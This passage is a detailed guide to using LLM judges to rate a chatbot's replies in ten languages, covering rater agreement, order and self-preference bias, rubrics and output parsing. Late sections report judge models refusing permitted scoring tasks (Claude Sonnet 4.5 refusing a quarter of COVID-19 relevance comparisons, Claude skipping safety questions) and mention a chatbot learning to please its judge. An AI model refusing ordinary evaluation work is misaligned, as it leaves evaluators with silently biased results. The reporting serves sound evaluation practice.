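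Gemini won mostly where people agreed least. Of its 25 wins, 20 came from the 32 language pairs that don't include English. The paper describes these as mostly low-resource pairs, but the languages are German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which all have plenty of digital text. The raters' skill or training may better explain the low agreement, a possibility Almaghout and colleagues also raise.

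The 2025 data are more informative about languages like Khmer and Amharic. For translation from English to Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, people agreed very little with each other or with the models. For English to Bhojpuri, spoken in India and Nepal, people agreed with each other much more than the models agreed with them. A low-resource language can therefore lack a usable human standard, or have one that the judges fail to meet.

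Translation into Egyptian Arabic produced the largest gap. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the human raters scored these zero, as instructed. Human alpha was above 0.90, partly because the zeros were so far from the other scores. The models had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores for accuracy, so their alpha with the human raters was negative. This was an error by the models rather than a difference in taste, because the rubric required a zero.

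On the 70 pairs, most models matched or beat human agreement on the number of major errors but fell short of it on minor errors, which often decide the ranking of good translation systems.

A judge can also help find problems in human ratings. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, the two human rounds had an alpha near or below zero, and Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues took this as a sign that something was wrong with one of the rounds. Such a gap is worth investigating, but the raters the model agreed with might share its rating habits, so a third reader should check.

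### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal test of whether a judge can replace a human rater. At least three people rate the same texts, usually 50 to 100. The researcher sets each rater aside in turn and checks, text by text, whether the judge or that rater is closer to the remaining raters. If the human scores are 4, 4 and 2 and the judge gives a 4, the judge beats the third rater and ties with each of the others, and a tie counts for both sides.

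Suppose the judge is at least as close to the other raters as the first rater is on 80% of the texts, and the first rater is at least as close as the judge on 85%. The researcher subtracts an allowance for the cost of human work from the rater's figure. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 points for experts, 15 for trained annotators and 10 for crowdworkers. If the rater is an expert, the researcher therefore compares the judge's 80% with 65%. The judge beats that rater if its lead is statistically significant after a correction for testing several raters, and it passes if it beats at least half of them. A judge can therefore pass despite being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. The result depends heavily on the allowance. Above 30 points, almost every model passed on almost every dataset, and below 5 almost none did.

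Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were among the strongest. On a set of news summaries, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and factual consistency, so a team should test each quality separately. The test can go wrong when most texts get the same score. Raters had given 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, and Mistral 7B passed by also giving mostly top scores. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving the rarer scores more weight.

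Disagreement among the raters weakens the test in two ways. When the remaining raters contradict each other, luck partly determines whether the judge or the excluded rater comes closer to them, so a good judge may fail for lack of statistical power. But if the raters are careless or unqualified, a mediocre judge may beat them easily. Calderon and colleagues recommend always reporting how well the raters agree and, if they agree poorly, using more texts and an allowance of at most 10 points. Those precautions help with noise, but they don't make up for careless or unqualified raters.

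The requirement for shared raters is awkward when volunteers can each rate only a few texts. *AltRA-Test* (November 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of texts and a few human ratings for each, replaces one rating per text with the judge's, and checks that agreement within the panel doesn't fall by more than a set margin. About 100 texts were often enough. Models passed in about half of the real-world setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

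### Texts with several reasonable scores

A single reader may also think that either a 3 or a 4 would be fair. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when such raters have to pick one answer. Suppose 40% of raters think a comment is clearly toxic, 30% think it clearly isn't, and 30% find both answers reasonable. If the undecided raters split evenly, 55% of all raters will answer "toxic" and 45% "not toxic". A second comment that 55% firmly consider toxic and 45% firmly consider not toxic would get the same result, but only 55% of raters would accept the label "toxic" for it, compared with 70% for the first comment.

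Guerdan and colleagues proved that forced choices can't recover this lost information unless the options cover every combination of reasonable answers. For a yes-or-no question, that means adding a "maybe" for cases in which both answers are reasonable. Alternatively, raters can mark every answer they would accept. Collecting more forced choices and comparing the whole distribution doesn't solve the problem, because the two comments above have identical distributions.

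Forcing raters to pick one answer can change which judge looks best, because people and models may handle doubtful cases differently. If people tend to answer "not toxic" when unsure and a judge tends to answer "toxic", they will appear to disagree even when both would accept either answer. In an experiment on online comments with eight commercial models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first against forced choices and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When Guerdan and colleagues instead used all the answers that raters considered reasonable, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral's were. This was the most striking result among 11 rating tasks, so a team shouldn't expect such a reversal every time. But asking raters to mark every acceptable score takes little effort compared with finding more raters.

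### Is matching people enough?

One view is that an LLM judge is acceptable if it agrees with human raters as well as they agree with each other. Readers contradict one another, and an additional human rater would be noisy too, so it would be odd to reject a judge for disagreeing with one of them. The standard is also practical because it doesn't require a correct answer, which nobody has.

A judge can meet this standard by ignoring a minority of readers. Suppose 80% of readers find a form of address acceptable and 20% find it rude. Two readers chosen at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A judge that always answers "acceptable" agrees with a random reader 80% of the time, which is more often than readers agree with each other, but it is wrong for everyone in the minority. Calderon and colleagues proved more generally that the best possible judge on their measure always returns the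 majority label or, for numerical scores, the mean. They suggest giving more weight to texts that a single rater flags as offensive, or to raters from the affected group.

Replacing the whole panel with a judge is also different from replacing one rater. A panel of three random readers has a 49% chance of including at least one who finds the address rude, and that person's score would alert the team. If the judge rates everything alone, the team loses that warning.

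The first view seems right for grammar and most of fluency, if people agree reasonably well. Where they don't, as in many of the 70 language pairs, matching them is a weak standard. The objection is stronger for tone and offensiveness, and a team should compare the judge with each relevant group of readers separately. That may be impossible with only three readers of Khmer. In that case, the team can't claim to have measured how Khmer speakers in general perceive the tone.

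### What to write down before scoring

Once the team has seen the scores, it will be tempted to choose the target that makes its judge or its chatbot look best. It should settle these points in writing first:

- The target for each quality, such as the average adult native reader for fluency and customers in a named region for tone.
- The language variety, and the score for a good reply in the wrong one.
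- Who the raters are, how many will rate each text, and which background details to record so that the team can compare groups.
- Whether raters must choose one score or may mark every score they find reasonable, and who decides doubtful cases.
- Which mistakes justify correcting a rating or dropping a rater. Disagreeing with the majority should not be enough.
- How the team will combine ratings, with a rule for reporting divided texts separately and a commitment to keep every individual score.
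- The agreement measure, the level the judge must reach, any allowance for cost, and the minimum human agreement below which the team will report no result for that language.

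## Choosing the judge, the question format and the prompt

Once the team has written down what it wants to measure, it has to pick a model as the judge, decide whether to show the model one reply or two, write a rubric, choose the language of the instructions and decide whether to use more than one judge. The evidence on showing two replies is fairly good, but the evidence on the language of the instructions is fairly poor.

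### The judge model

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compared the influence of the model with that of the prompt. It tested nine prompting strategies on four open models (Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) in 27 languages, 18 of them low-resource. Some strategies added examples of good and bad texts, asked for step-by-step reasoning or gave the judge the role of an evaluator for that task and language. Others changed the language of the instructions or had the judge translate the text into English first. The judges produced 1.07 million scores from 1 to 5 for translations, summaries, answers to questions and solutions to maths problems.

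Mehrabi and colleagues measured each influence with eta squared, the share of the total variation in scores that goes with one factor. The total variation is the sum of every score's squared distance from the overall mean. The judge's share is the same sum with each score replaced by its judge's average score, divided by the total. Eta squared was 0.087 for the judge and 0.012 for the prompting strategy, so the judge accounted for about seven times as much variation as the prompting strategy.

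The interaction between judge and strategy, which measures how far a strategy's effect depends on the judge, had an eta squared of 0.056. If a prompt raises one judge's scores by half a point and lowers another's by the same amount, its average effect is zero but the interaction is large. A prompt that works well with one judge may therefore work poorly with another.

These figures measure how much the scores move, not how accurate they are. If one judge scores every text half a point lower than another, the judge's share increases even if both rank the texts identically. The prompt looks more important in the study's comparison with human scores, which covered 12,565 machine translations involving African languages. Aya's scores correlated with human scores at 0.22 when the instructions were in the target language and at 0.40 when the prompt gave it an evaluator role. With that role, the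 four judges' correlations ranged only from 0.37 to 0.42.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of replies in seven languages, including Urdu and Yoruba. It scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 for each possible verdict so that a judge can't do well by always giving the most common one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average (49.4 out of 100), followed by GPT-5 (46.8), and came first in every language except Urdu. But when the results were split by individual qualities such as naturalness and truthfulness, it led in only 12 of the 35 combinations of language and quality, and eight other judges led in the rest. Some of those wins are probably luck, since each language other than English had at most 200 pairs and only one person labelled each pair. A strong general model is a sensible default, but a high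 average rank doesn't guarantee that it rates naturalness well in Yoruba.

A cheaper judge may not be worth the savings in low-resource languages. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) compares judges' verdicts on the same answers in English and 22 other languages. GPT-6.1's verdicts matched its own English ones 97.8% of the time, compared with 93.4% for Jev, a much cheaper judge. The gap between the two judges was small in languages with plenty of data and larger in most low-resource ones. The test used knowledge questions, for which the correct verdict is the same in every language, so it is weak evidence of how well either judge rates fluency.

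### One reply or two

The best evidence on pointwise and pairwise judging across many languages comes from *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025). Its dataset has 6,423 prompts in 47 language varieties, each with two model responses. Native speakers from the relevant regions rated the responses from 1 to 5 for fluency, tone, local tone or local factual accuracy. At least three people rated each pair, giving 81,014 ratings. Their alpha was 0.84, so the human ratings are an unusually reliable standard.

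The researchers then had eight models score about 1,770 of these pairs, showing them either one response or both in each call. They checked whether each judge's scores ranked the two responses the same way as the human scores, including ties. They never asked the judges directly which response was better. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Macro-F1 of scores | Preference accuracy (%) |
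|---|---|---|
| One response, no rubric | 22.3 | 38.7 |
| One response, rubric | 32.2 | 41.7 |
| One response, rubric and three graded examples | 33.8 | 44.0 |
| Two responses, no rubric | 37.4 | 57.0 |
| Two responses, rubric | 38.5 | 59.2 |

Scoring two responses together raised one model's preference accuracy from 41.7% to 59.2%, and the other seven models gained between 10 and 18 points. Part of the gain may come from ties, because a judge that scores responses separately on a five-point scale will often give both the same number by coincidence. But the scores also moved closer to the human ones, so seeing a second response seems to help the judge use the scale. An accuracy of 59.2% is still far from perfect, and guessing among the three outcomes would be right a third of the time.

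Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found a similar advantage for ranking chatbots. A single judge may favor a particular chatbot's style, and adding more questions won't average that out. Anand estimated what share of the variation in one judge's average scores would reflect differences between chatbots that judges agree on, if that judge rated unlimited questions. With a generic rubric from 0 to 5, the share was 0.80 for six current judges on the questions from Zheng and colleagues. When judges instead chose between each chatbot's answer and one from GPT-4o mini, the share was 0.99. The pairwise test covered only 11 chatbots and four judges, and judges can also agree because they share a bias.

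In a study of Indic languages that Doğruöz and colleagues describe, LLM judges also agreed with people more on pairwise choices (average kappa 0.49) than on direct scores (0.31). However, pairwise agreement was very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

The case for pointwise judging is that comparing two texts can draw the judge's attention to irrelevant differences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) shows that a model can win comparisons by adding features that the judge happens to favor, and that absolute scores are harder to manipulate this way. Length is likely one such feature. In the PRIMEAPE data, 10 of the 12 judges chose the longer reply more often than people did. When one reply was at least twice as long as the other, judges picked it for overall quality 9.1 percentage points more often than people did.

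For the chatbot team, scoring two replies in one call seems best, since each reply still gets its own score from 1 to 5. But the score may depend on the other reply, because a mediocre answer looks good next to a poor one. The team could use replies from the previous version of its chatbot as the comparison every time. But if that version was especially bad in Khmer, the new version's Khmer scores might be too high relative to its Polish ones.

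### Order effects

Many judges favour a reply because of its position in the prompt. In Anand's pairwise test, a chatbot won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of win rates was 7.0 points, so answer order alone could produce an improvement of typical size.

The direction and size of position bias depend on the judge. On English news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed when the two summaries were swapped. It chose the second slot both times in 794 of them and the first slot both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no overall preference for either slot.

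A judge with almost no average preference for either position can still change many of its verdicts when the replies swap places. In the PRIMEAPE tests, Qwen3 32B had almost no net preference, but only 68% of its verdicts stayed the same after the swap, compared with 87% for Claude Sonnet 4. The average preference for the first position was stronger in English, Norwegian and Spanish than in Hindi, Yoruba and French, so a correction based on English data could be wrong for other languages.

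The remedy is to judge every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. If the judge picks a winner, the usual rule, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to accept the choice if it stays the same in both orders and record a tie if it changes. If the judge scores both replies, the team can average each reply's two scores. Suppose two replies both deserve a 3, but the judge gives an extra point to whichever comes first. They get 4 and 3 in one order and 3 and 4 in the other, so both average 3.5. Averaging removes the unfair difference but leaves both scores half a point too high.

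A tie under this rule may mean that the replies are equally good or that the judge is unreliable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that 76% of verdicts from the small Llama 3 8B changed when the replies were swapped, so most pairs would end up as ties. The team should keep both original verdicts, since forced choices between nearly equal texts are often unstable anyway.

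*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that the order in which a rubric lists the scores can also bias a pointwise judge, and suggests averaging the ratings over several orders.

### Rubrics, examples and explanations

Rubrics help most when the judge sees one text at a time. In MENLO, they added 4.3 points of macro-F1 on average in pointwise judging but less than one point in pairwise judging. The gains varied by model, from ten points for GPT-4.1 to one for o3. Adding three graded examples to a pointwise prompt improved macro-F1 by one to eight points but hardly changed preference accuracy. A team with little time from Khmer readers should probably have them rate test replies before they write graded examples.

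The scale and reference answers can also matter. Anand replaced the generic rubric with the original instructions from Zheng and colleagues, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and supply reference answers for maths, reasoning and coding. The share of score variation due to real differences between chatbots rose from 4.8% to 8.4%. The instructions, scale and reference answers all changed at once, so it's unclear which one helped.

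Simple wording is important, especially outside English. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote the same 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations as positive and negative sentences, in Korean and English, and six low-cost models applied them. On short test cases, average agreement (kappa) between models from different companies was 0.83 for positive Korean criteria but 0.51 for negative ones. The drop in English was smaller, from 0.89 to 0.78. When given the negative criterion that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing", Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarized but still returned the verdict "violated".

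Asking for an explanation before the verdict has mixed effects. In the PRIMEAPE study, explanations raised average macro-F1 by 1.4 points when judges rated all five qualities in one call, but lowered it by 1.5 points when each quality had a separate call. Most of the gain came from the three weakest models, while six of the other nine did worse. Step-by-step prompts can also cause parse failures.

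A judge's explanation is poor evidence that its verdict is right. Mikhailov and colleagues asked people to identify which reply a judge's explanation supported, without showing them the replies. When the verdict disagreed with the human label, the explanation still clearly supported the judge's choice in 87% of cases. A team that can't read Amharic might find such an explanation convincing even when the judge is wrong about an Amharic text.

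### The language of the instructions

The team could write its instructions and rubric in English for all ten languages or translate them into each one. Translating the instructions made a large difference to some judges' scores in Mehrabi and colleagues' study, raising Gemma 3's mean score by 0.83 and lowering Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Aya's scores for Yoruba fell by 2.16 points, more than half the range of the scale.

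These shifts don't show which language makes the judge more accurate. About two-thirds of the texts were human-written references, such as professional translations, and had no human scores. If nearly all of them deserve a 5, a prompt that raises the average score looks like an improvement even if it just makes the judge give everything a 5. To tell the difference, the study would need bad texts as well as good ones.

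The comparison on African-language translations did include texts of varying quality, along with human scores. Changing the instructions from English to the target language raised Gemma's correlation with the human scores from 0.41 to 0.46 and lowered Aya's from 0.33 to 0.22. The two Qwen models improved by about 0.02. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated prompts, so bad translations may explain part of Aya's decline.

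Other studies mostly favour English instructions. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, used an English prompt that names the target language because it performed better. Across all their Korean conversations, Han and Kim found that models agreed with each other more when the rubrics were in English (a kappa of 0.745) than when they were in Korean (0.687). They had no human labels, so the models may have made the same mistakes more often in English. Claude drafted all the rubrics, and no person reviewed them before they were used.

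Some evidence supports translating the judge's instructions and rubric. GPT-4o's evaluations of coding agents were more stable with Hindi instructions than with English ones, according to *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), though the instruction language mattered less for Arabic. English rubrics may also favour English answers. In exploratory checks, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that English replies to Spanish prompts often scored higher than Spanish replies, and that translating the rubric raised the Spanish scores.

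English instructions that name the text's language and region are a reasonable starting point, because they avoid ten translations that the team may be unable to check. The team can test translated instructions in the three languages for which it has readers, but a good result in Polish wouldn't show that the judge needs Khmer instructions to rate Khmer text.

### Judges that favour their own family

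A judge may give higher scores to text from itself or a related model, which researchers call self-preference. Mikhailov and colleagues tested 12 pairings of a judge with a related text generator, and nine showed self-preference of 5 to 11 percentage points. The largest was GPT-5's preference for replies from GPT-4. The effect was strongest for overall quality and naturalness, which is a problem for a team that wants to measure fluency.

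Hiding which model wrote a text barely reduces a judge's bias towards its own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than other judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. Detailed criteria don't solve the problem either, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still finds the bias when judges use rubrics.

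Some apparent self-preference may be accurate, because a strong model can both judge and write well. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) adjusted for this by subtracting human scores and the average effect across unrelated judges. It found no significant self-preference in any of three model families in a multilingual test, so the bias seems common but not universal.

The obvious precaution is to choose a judge from a different model family than the chatbot. This is easy in English but may be difficult in Khmer or Amharic, which few models handle well. The team might have to choose between a judge from the chatbot's family that handles Khmer well and an unrelated one that handles it poorly. It could run both and report the difference between their ratings, but that wouldn't show which judge was right.

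### One judge or several

Several judges provide less extra information than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of English sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

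k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Qwen3 32B. On a second dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the best judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

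Voting didn't help in the multilingual PRIMEAPE tests either. A majority vote of the five best judges had a macro-F1 of 48.9, slightly below the 49.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five judges agreed on a verdict that contradicted the human label. Choosing models from different companies may not make the errors much more independent. Han and Kim found almost the same agreement between models from the same company as between models from different companies.

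Combining models can still work for other tasks, as with the three-model judge that found more translation errors than any single model. Kohli's comparison is with the best judge, which the team can identify only if it has human labels. In Khmer, the team may not know which judge is best, and averaging two or three at least avoids relying entirely on the worst. Two strong judges seem enough to reveal large disagreements, and the money for a fifth would be better spent on human ratings.

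### Judges trained for the task

Researchers can also train a model specifically to judge. The amount of data varies widely:

| Trained judge | Training data | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whitehouse and colleagues' Qwen3 4B and Llama 4 Scout | About 4,400 response pairs in 47 language varieties | Native speakers |
| Zubiaga and colleagues' Llama and Latxa models | 100,000 English examples, with machine translations into Spanish and Basque | GPT models |
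| OmniScore | 539,015 examples in 107 languages | GPT-4.1 |

Training judges on human ratings worked well in MENLO, where Whitehouse and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward scores that matched the human ones. Llama 4 Scout's preference accuracy rose from 56.3% to 62.6%, the best of any judge they tested, and they describe its overall agreement as comparable to that of human annotators. Results still varied greatly by language, with the trained Qwen3 4B ranging from 82.1% for Turkish to 37.9% for Bengali. Training on English alone did not transfer well to the other languages.

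The trained judges also overestimated progress. Whitehouse and colleagues used one of them to supply rewards for improving Qwen3 4B as a chatbot, then compared the new version with the old in ten languages. The average improvement was 0.86 points according to the trained Llama 4 Scout judge, but 0.36 according to people. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, gave an estimate of 1.16 across all 47 varieties. Both judges correctly detected an improvement, but the trained judge's estimate was more than twice the human one. One possible reason is that the chatbot learned to produce text that judges score highly, which only partly overlaps with what readers like.

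Artificial training labels can make a judge look better than it is. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, trained judges for English, Spanish and Basque. One test used answers that GPT-4o had written to deserve particular scores. On the Basque answers, a trained 8-billion-parameter version of Latxa, a model built for Basque, had a correlation of 0.81 with those scores, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.2. On a second dataset, scored by humans, training lowered the 70-billion-parameter Latxa's correlation in Basque from 0.42 to 0.34, while GPT-5.2's was 0.61. Training improved the 8-billion-parameter model on both datasets, but GPT-5.2, a strong general model, was the better judge of the unfamiliar second dataset.

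*Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) presents OmniScore, a family of small models that output scores directly instead of writing text. Each model always returns the same score for the same input. On 8,617 human-rated texts in six languages, the best version was off by 0.78 points on average, compared with 0.92 for Gemini 3 Flash. The two came within a point of the human score about equally often (74% and 73%). But the human scores averaged 4.33 out of 5, so a scorer could get a fairly low error by always giving scores near 4. The best version of OmniScore cost about 3 cents per 1,000 texts. Alam and colleagues warn that OmniScore probably inherits GPT-4.1's biases.

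The chatbot team has too few ratings to train its own judge, so it would do better to start with a strong general model and use OmniScore as a cheap way to detect changes between chatbot versions.

### A specification for ten languages

The team could begin with these settings:

| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Judges | Two strong current models from different developers, unrelated to the chatbot's model where possible, with exact versions and dates recorded |
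| Format | The new chatbot's reply and the previous version's reply to the same question, with separate scores for each |
| Order | Both orders, averaging each reply's two scores and keeping the originals |
| Qualities | Fluency and tone in the same call |
| Rubric | Five levels per quality, in short positive sentences |
| Examples | None, unless they improve agreement with readers |
| Instructions | English, naming the language and region |
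| Output | One sentence of explanation, then the scores |
| Combining judges | A separate result for each judge, plus their average |

For Khmer fluency, the prompt might read:

> Rate two customer-service replies written for adult Khmer readers in Cambodia. Give each reply its own fluency score. The two scores may be equal.
>
> 5: A native reader would notice nothing odd.
> 4: One or two phrases sound unnatural, but the meaning is clear.
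> 3: Many phrases sound unnatural, but the meaning is clear.
> 2: The reader has to guess the meaning in places.
> 1: Most of the reply is hard to understand, or it is in another language.

Judging 300 replies in each of ten languages, in two orders and with two judges, takes 12,000 calls. At the prices Popov and colleagues paid for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, these calls would cost roughly $300.

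## Getting a usable score from the judge's output

The team's program has to find a score in the text returned by each of the plan's 12,000 calls. Some outputs will contain no score, and others will contain several numbers, so the program may pick the wrong one. In 2026 tests, the share of unusable outputs ranged from almost zero to more than 80%, depending on the model, the language and the prompt.

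### Kinds of failure

Many teams ask the judge to answer in JSON, a text format that puts named fields and their values inside braces. If the judge rates fluency from 1 to 5, a well-formed output for one reply would be `{"fluency": 4}`. The table gives an invented example of each common failure.

| Failure | Judge's output | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed JSON | `{"fluency": 4 "tone": 5}` | A comma is missing, so the program can't read the fields |
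| Verbal grade | `{"fluency": "good"}` | "Good" could mean a 4 or a 5 |
| Range | `{"fluency": "3–4"}` | There are two scores |
| Score off the scale | `{"fluency": 8}` | The judge may have used a scale of 1 to 10 |
| Truncation | "The greeting is polite, but the second sentence" | The output reached its length limit before the score |
| Endless repetition | "The phrase is natural. The phrase is natural. The phrase…" | The output reached its limit after thousands of useless tokens |
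| Hedge | "It depends on how old the customer is." | There is no verdict |
| Refusal | "I can't evaluate this content." | The judge declined the task |
| Empty JSON | `{"fluency": ""}` | The format is valid, but there is no score |
| Number from the wrong place | "I'd give this a 4. Only sentence 2 sounds odd." | The program stores a 2 |

Empty JSON and misread numbers are the most dangerous failures because they may not raise an error. A program that checks only the format will count an empty answer as a success, and a badly written one may convert it to a zero, which lowers the average. The program should therefore check that every field contains a whole number from 1 to 5. A misread score can still fall within that range, so someone should also compare a sample of the stored scores with the original outputs.

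Judges that mark errors can also return error positions that are valid numbers but wrong. In the comparison of human and LLM ratings by Almaghout and colleagues, over 80% of the extracted error positions did not match the text the judge quoted. Models are poor at counting characters, so it is safer to ask for the quoted words and have the program find them in the translation. The mismatch matters less if the team only wants to count errors.

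### Failures by model, language and prompt

The most detailed evidence from languages other than English comes from *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, May 2026). Five code models wrote code comments in English, Dutch, Greek, Polish and Chinese. Human experts labelled 12,500 of the comments as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and noted which of 26 types of error each contained. Eight LLM judges then attempted the same task.

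Each prompt contained the list of error types, the original comment and five generated comments, and the judge had to return its findings as JSON. Katzy and colleagues translated the whole prompt, including the JSON field names, into the language of the comments. They ran the judges at temperature 0 and compared four prompts: a basic one, one with an instruction to reason step by step, one with the error definitions turned into a checklist, and one with the error types split across seven calls.

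Most judges rarely failed to return a usable score, but a few combinations of judge, prompt and language often did. The small open model gpt-oss-20b returned unreadable output on more than 20% of prompts. LongCat Flash Chat failed unusually often in every language when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3 VL 235B almost always returned readable JSON, but with the step-by-step prompt, more than 60% of its Polish answers and more than 80% of its Dutch answers were empty. Switching to another prompt eliminated the problem.

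Failures were slightly more common outside English overall, but they followed no pattern clear enough to predict which combination would break. The chatbot team therefore has to test the exact judge, prompt and language it plans to use. Making 50 trial calls per language with each of two judges would take 1,000 calls and cost about $25 at the prices assumed for the full run. If all 50 calls succeed, the true failure rate is probably below 6%. This would rule out a breakdown like the Dutch one, but a failure rate of 2% or 3% could easily go unnoticed.

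Judges produce unreadable output much less often when asked for a simpler answer. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), 16 small models judged whether answers to English maths, science and general-knowledge questions were correct. Thirteen gave one-word verdicts, and 11 of those returned a readable verdict at least 99.95% of the time, even though all were smaller than gpt-oss-20b. These judges probably failed less often because they only had to write "correct" or "incorrect" about one answer, while Katzy and colleagues' judges had to fill in a long list of error codes for five comments, often in a translated format.

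The program that read the one-word verdicts also had loose rules, and as a last resort it accepted the word "correct" anywhere in the output. Llama 3.2 1B returned a readable verdict 94% of the time but was right only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. The chatbot team needs only a few numbers per call, so its failure rate should be closer to that of the simple task, although neither study tested Khmer or Amharic.

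Even when the judges in the code-comment study returned usable output, their agreement with the experts varied widely by language. Katzy and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes confusing "correct" with "incorrect" more than confusing either with "partially correct". The best judges reached 0.6 to 0.8, but in Chinese every judge stayed below 0.3. Agreement in English was also unexpectedly low because the judges were harsher than the experts, although they tended to be too lenient in the other languages.

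That difference matters to anyone who uses a judge to compare languages. The experts rated one code model's comments correct 81% of the time in English and 11% in Chinese. A judge that is harsh in English and lenient in Chinese would make that gap look smaller than it is. The judges were also unreliable on language errors, often reporting mistakes that the experts had not marked. This suggests that they may also rate fluency poorly, though finding particular errors in code comments is harder than giving a customer-service reply a score from 1 to 5.

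### Which verdicts go missing

In practice, failures to return a usable verdict depend on the judge, the topic and the wording of the prompt. The average of the remaining verdicts can therefore be biased, whereas random failures would only make it slightly noisier.

In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals. Of 84,088 responses, 5,965 (7.1%) contained no readable answer. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to give one 22.3% of the time and Qwen3 30B 28.4%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash failed only four times in 8,190. Claude and Qwen often gave conditional answers, such as "This depends on…". A judge presumably hedges more on borderline cases, so discarding its hedged answers would remove many of the texts that are hardest to judge.

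The failure rate also varied across the conditions that Temkit compared to test whether a model's earlier answers in a conversation influence its next one. The model gave unreadable responses 9.7% of the time when it saw a question by itself and 6.3% of the time when it had already answered mostly "no" to other questions. Among readable responses, earlier answers shifted the next one by about five percentage points on average. The direction is unclear because the paper describes a pull towards the earlier answers, but its formula makes the negative average a shift away from them. Either way, the chatbot team should start a new conversation for every call.

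Refusals depend heavily on the topic and the model. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 judges kept their verdicts when the instructions were reworded. One task was to choose the more relevant of two passages about COVID-19. In 1,000 calls, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed answers. Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 5% of the same prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

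Counting Sonnet's refusals as formatting errors gives an error rate of 41.7%, but the rate was 22.4% among the 751 calls it didn't refuse. It helps to count the two separately because clearer formatting instructions can reduce malformed answers but are unlikely to stop refusals. Sonnet's rate of malformed answers depended on the wording of the prompt and was 32.7% in one group of prompts and 12.2% in the other. Two of the five wordings didn't explicitly limit the answer to a single letter.

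Providers usually mark a refusal in the data returned with the output, but their labels differ. Anthropic uses "refusal", many services that follow OpenAI's format use "content_filter", and Google's labels include "SAFETY". Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a program that recognizes only one company's label will report no refusals from the others.

Refusals can go unnoticed for a long time. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) used Claude to score six Portuguese-language models on questions that included six about safety. Claude refused to score answers to two of the safety questions, whatever the answers said. Anthropic's service returns a refusal as a normal response, not an error, so the program averaged the scores for the other four. Menezes and colleagues then found the same gap in eight files of older results. Zhu's study also lost all 14 responses to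 two of its questions.

Claude skipped the same two questions for every model, so the comparison between models was still fair. But the safety average covered only four questions, and the two missing ones may well have been the most sensitive. A customer-service team's average could likewise leave out replies to messages about medicines, threats or self-harm, where tone matters most.

A simple audit can find many of these problems before anyone looks at the averages. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five judges score two AI coaches for dental hygiene students on seven qualities. Their procedure checks each combination of judge and quality for missing scores, scores off the scale, duplicated columns and scores that never vary. The team then has to repair, rerun or flag any combination with a problem. A column of identical scores may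 mean the judge is stuck on one number, and two identical columns may mean the program copied one quality's scores into another's column.

The texts being rated can be incomplete too. DeShong and colleagues found that some answers from one coach, based on Qwen3 8B, had been cut off, and that their slight preference for the other coach depended partly on those answers. A low score for a cut-off answer may be accurate, but it reflects the length limit more than the coach's ability.

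### Reading scores with a program

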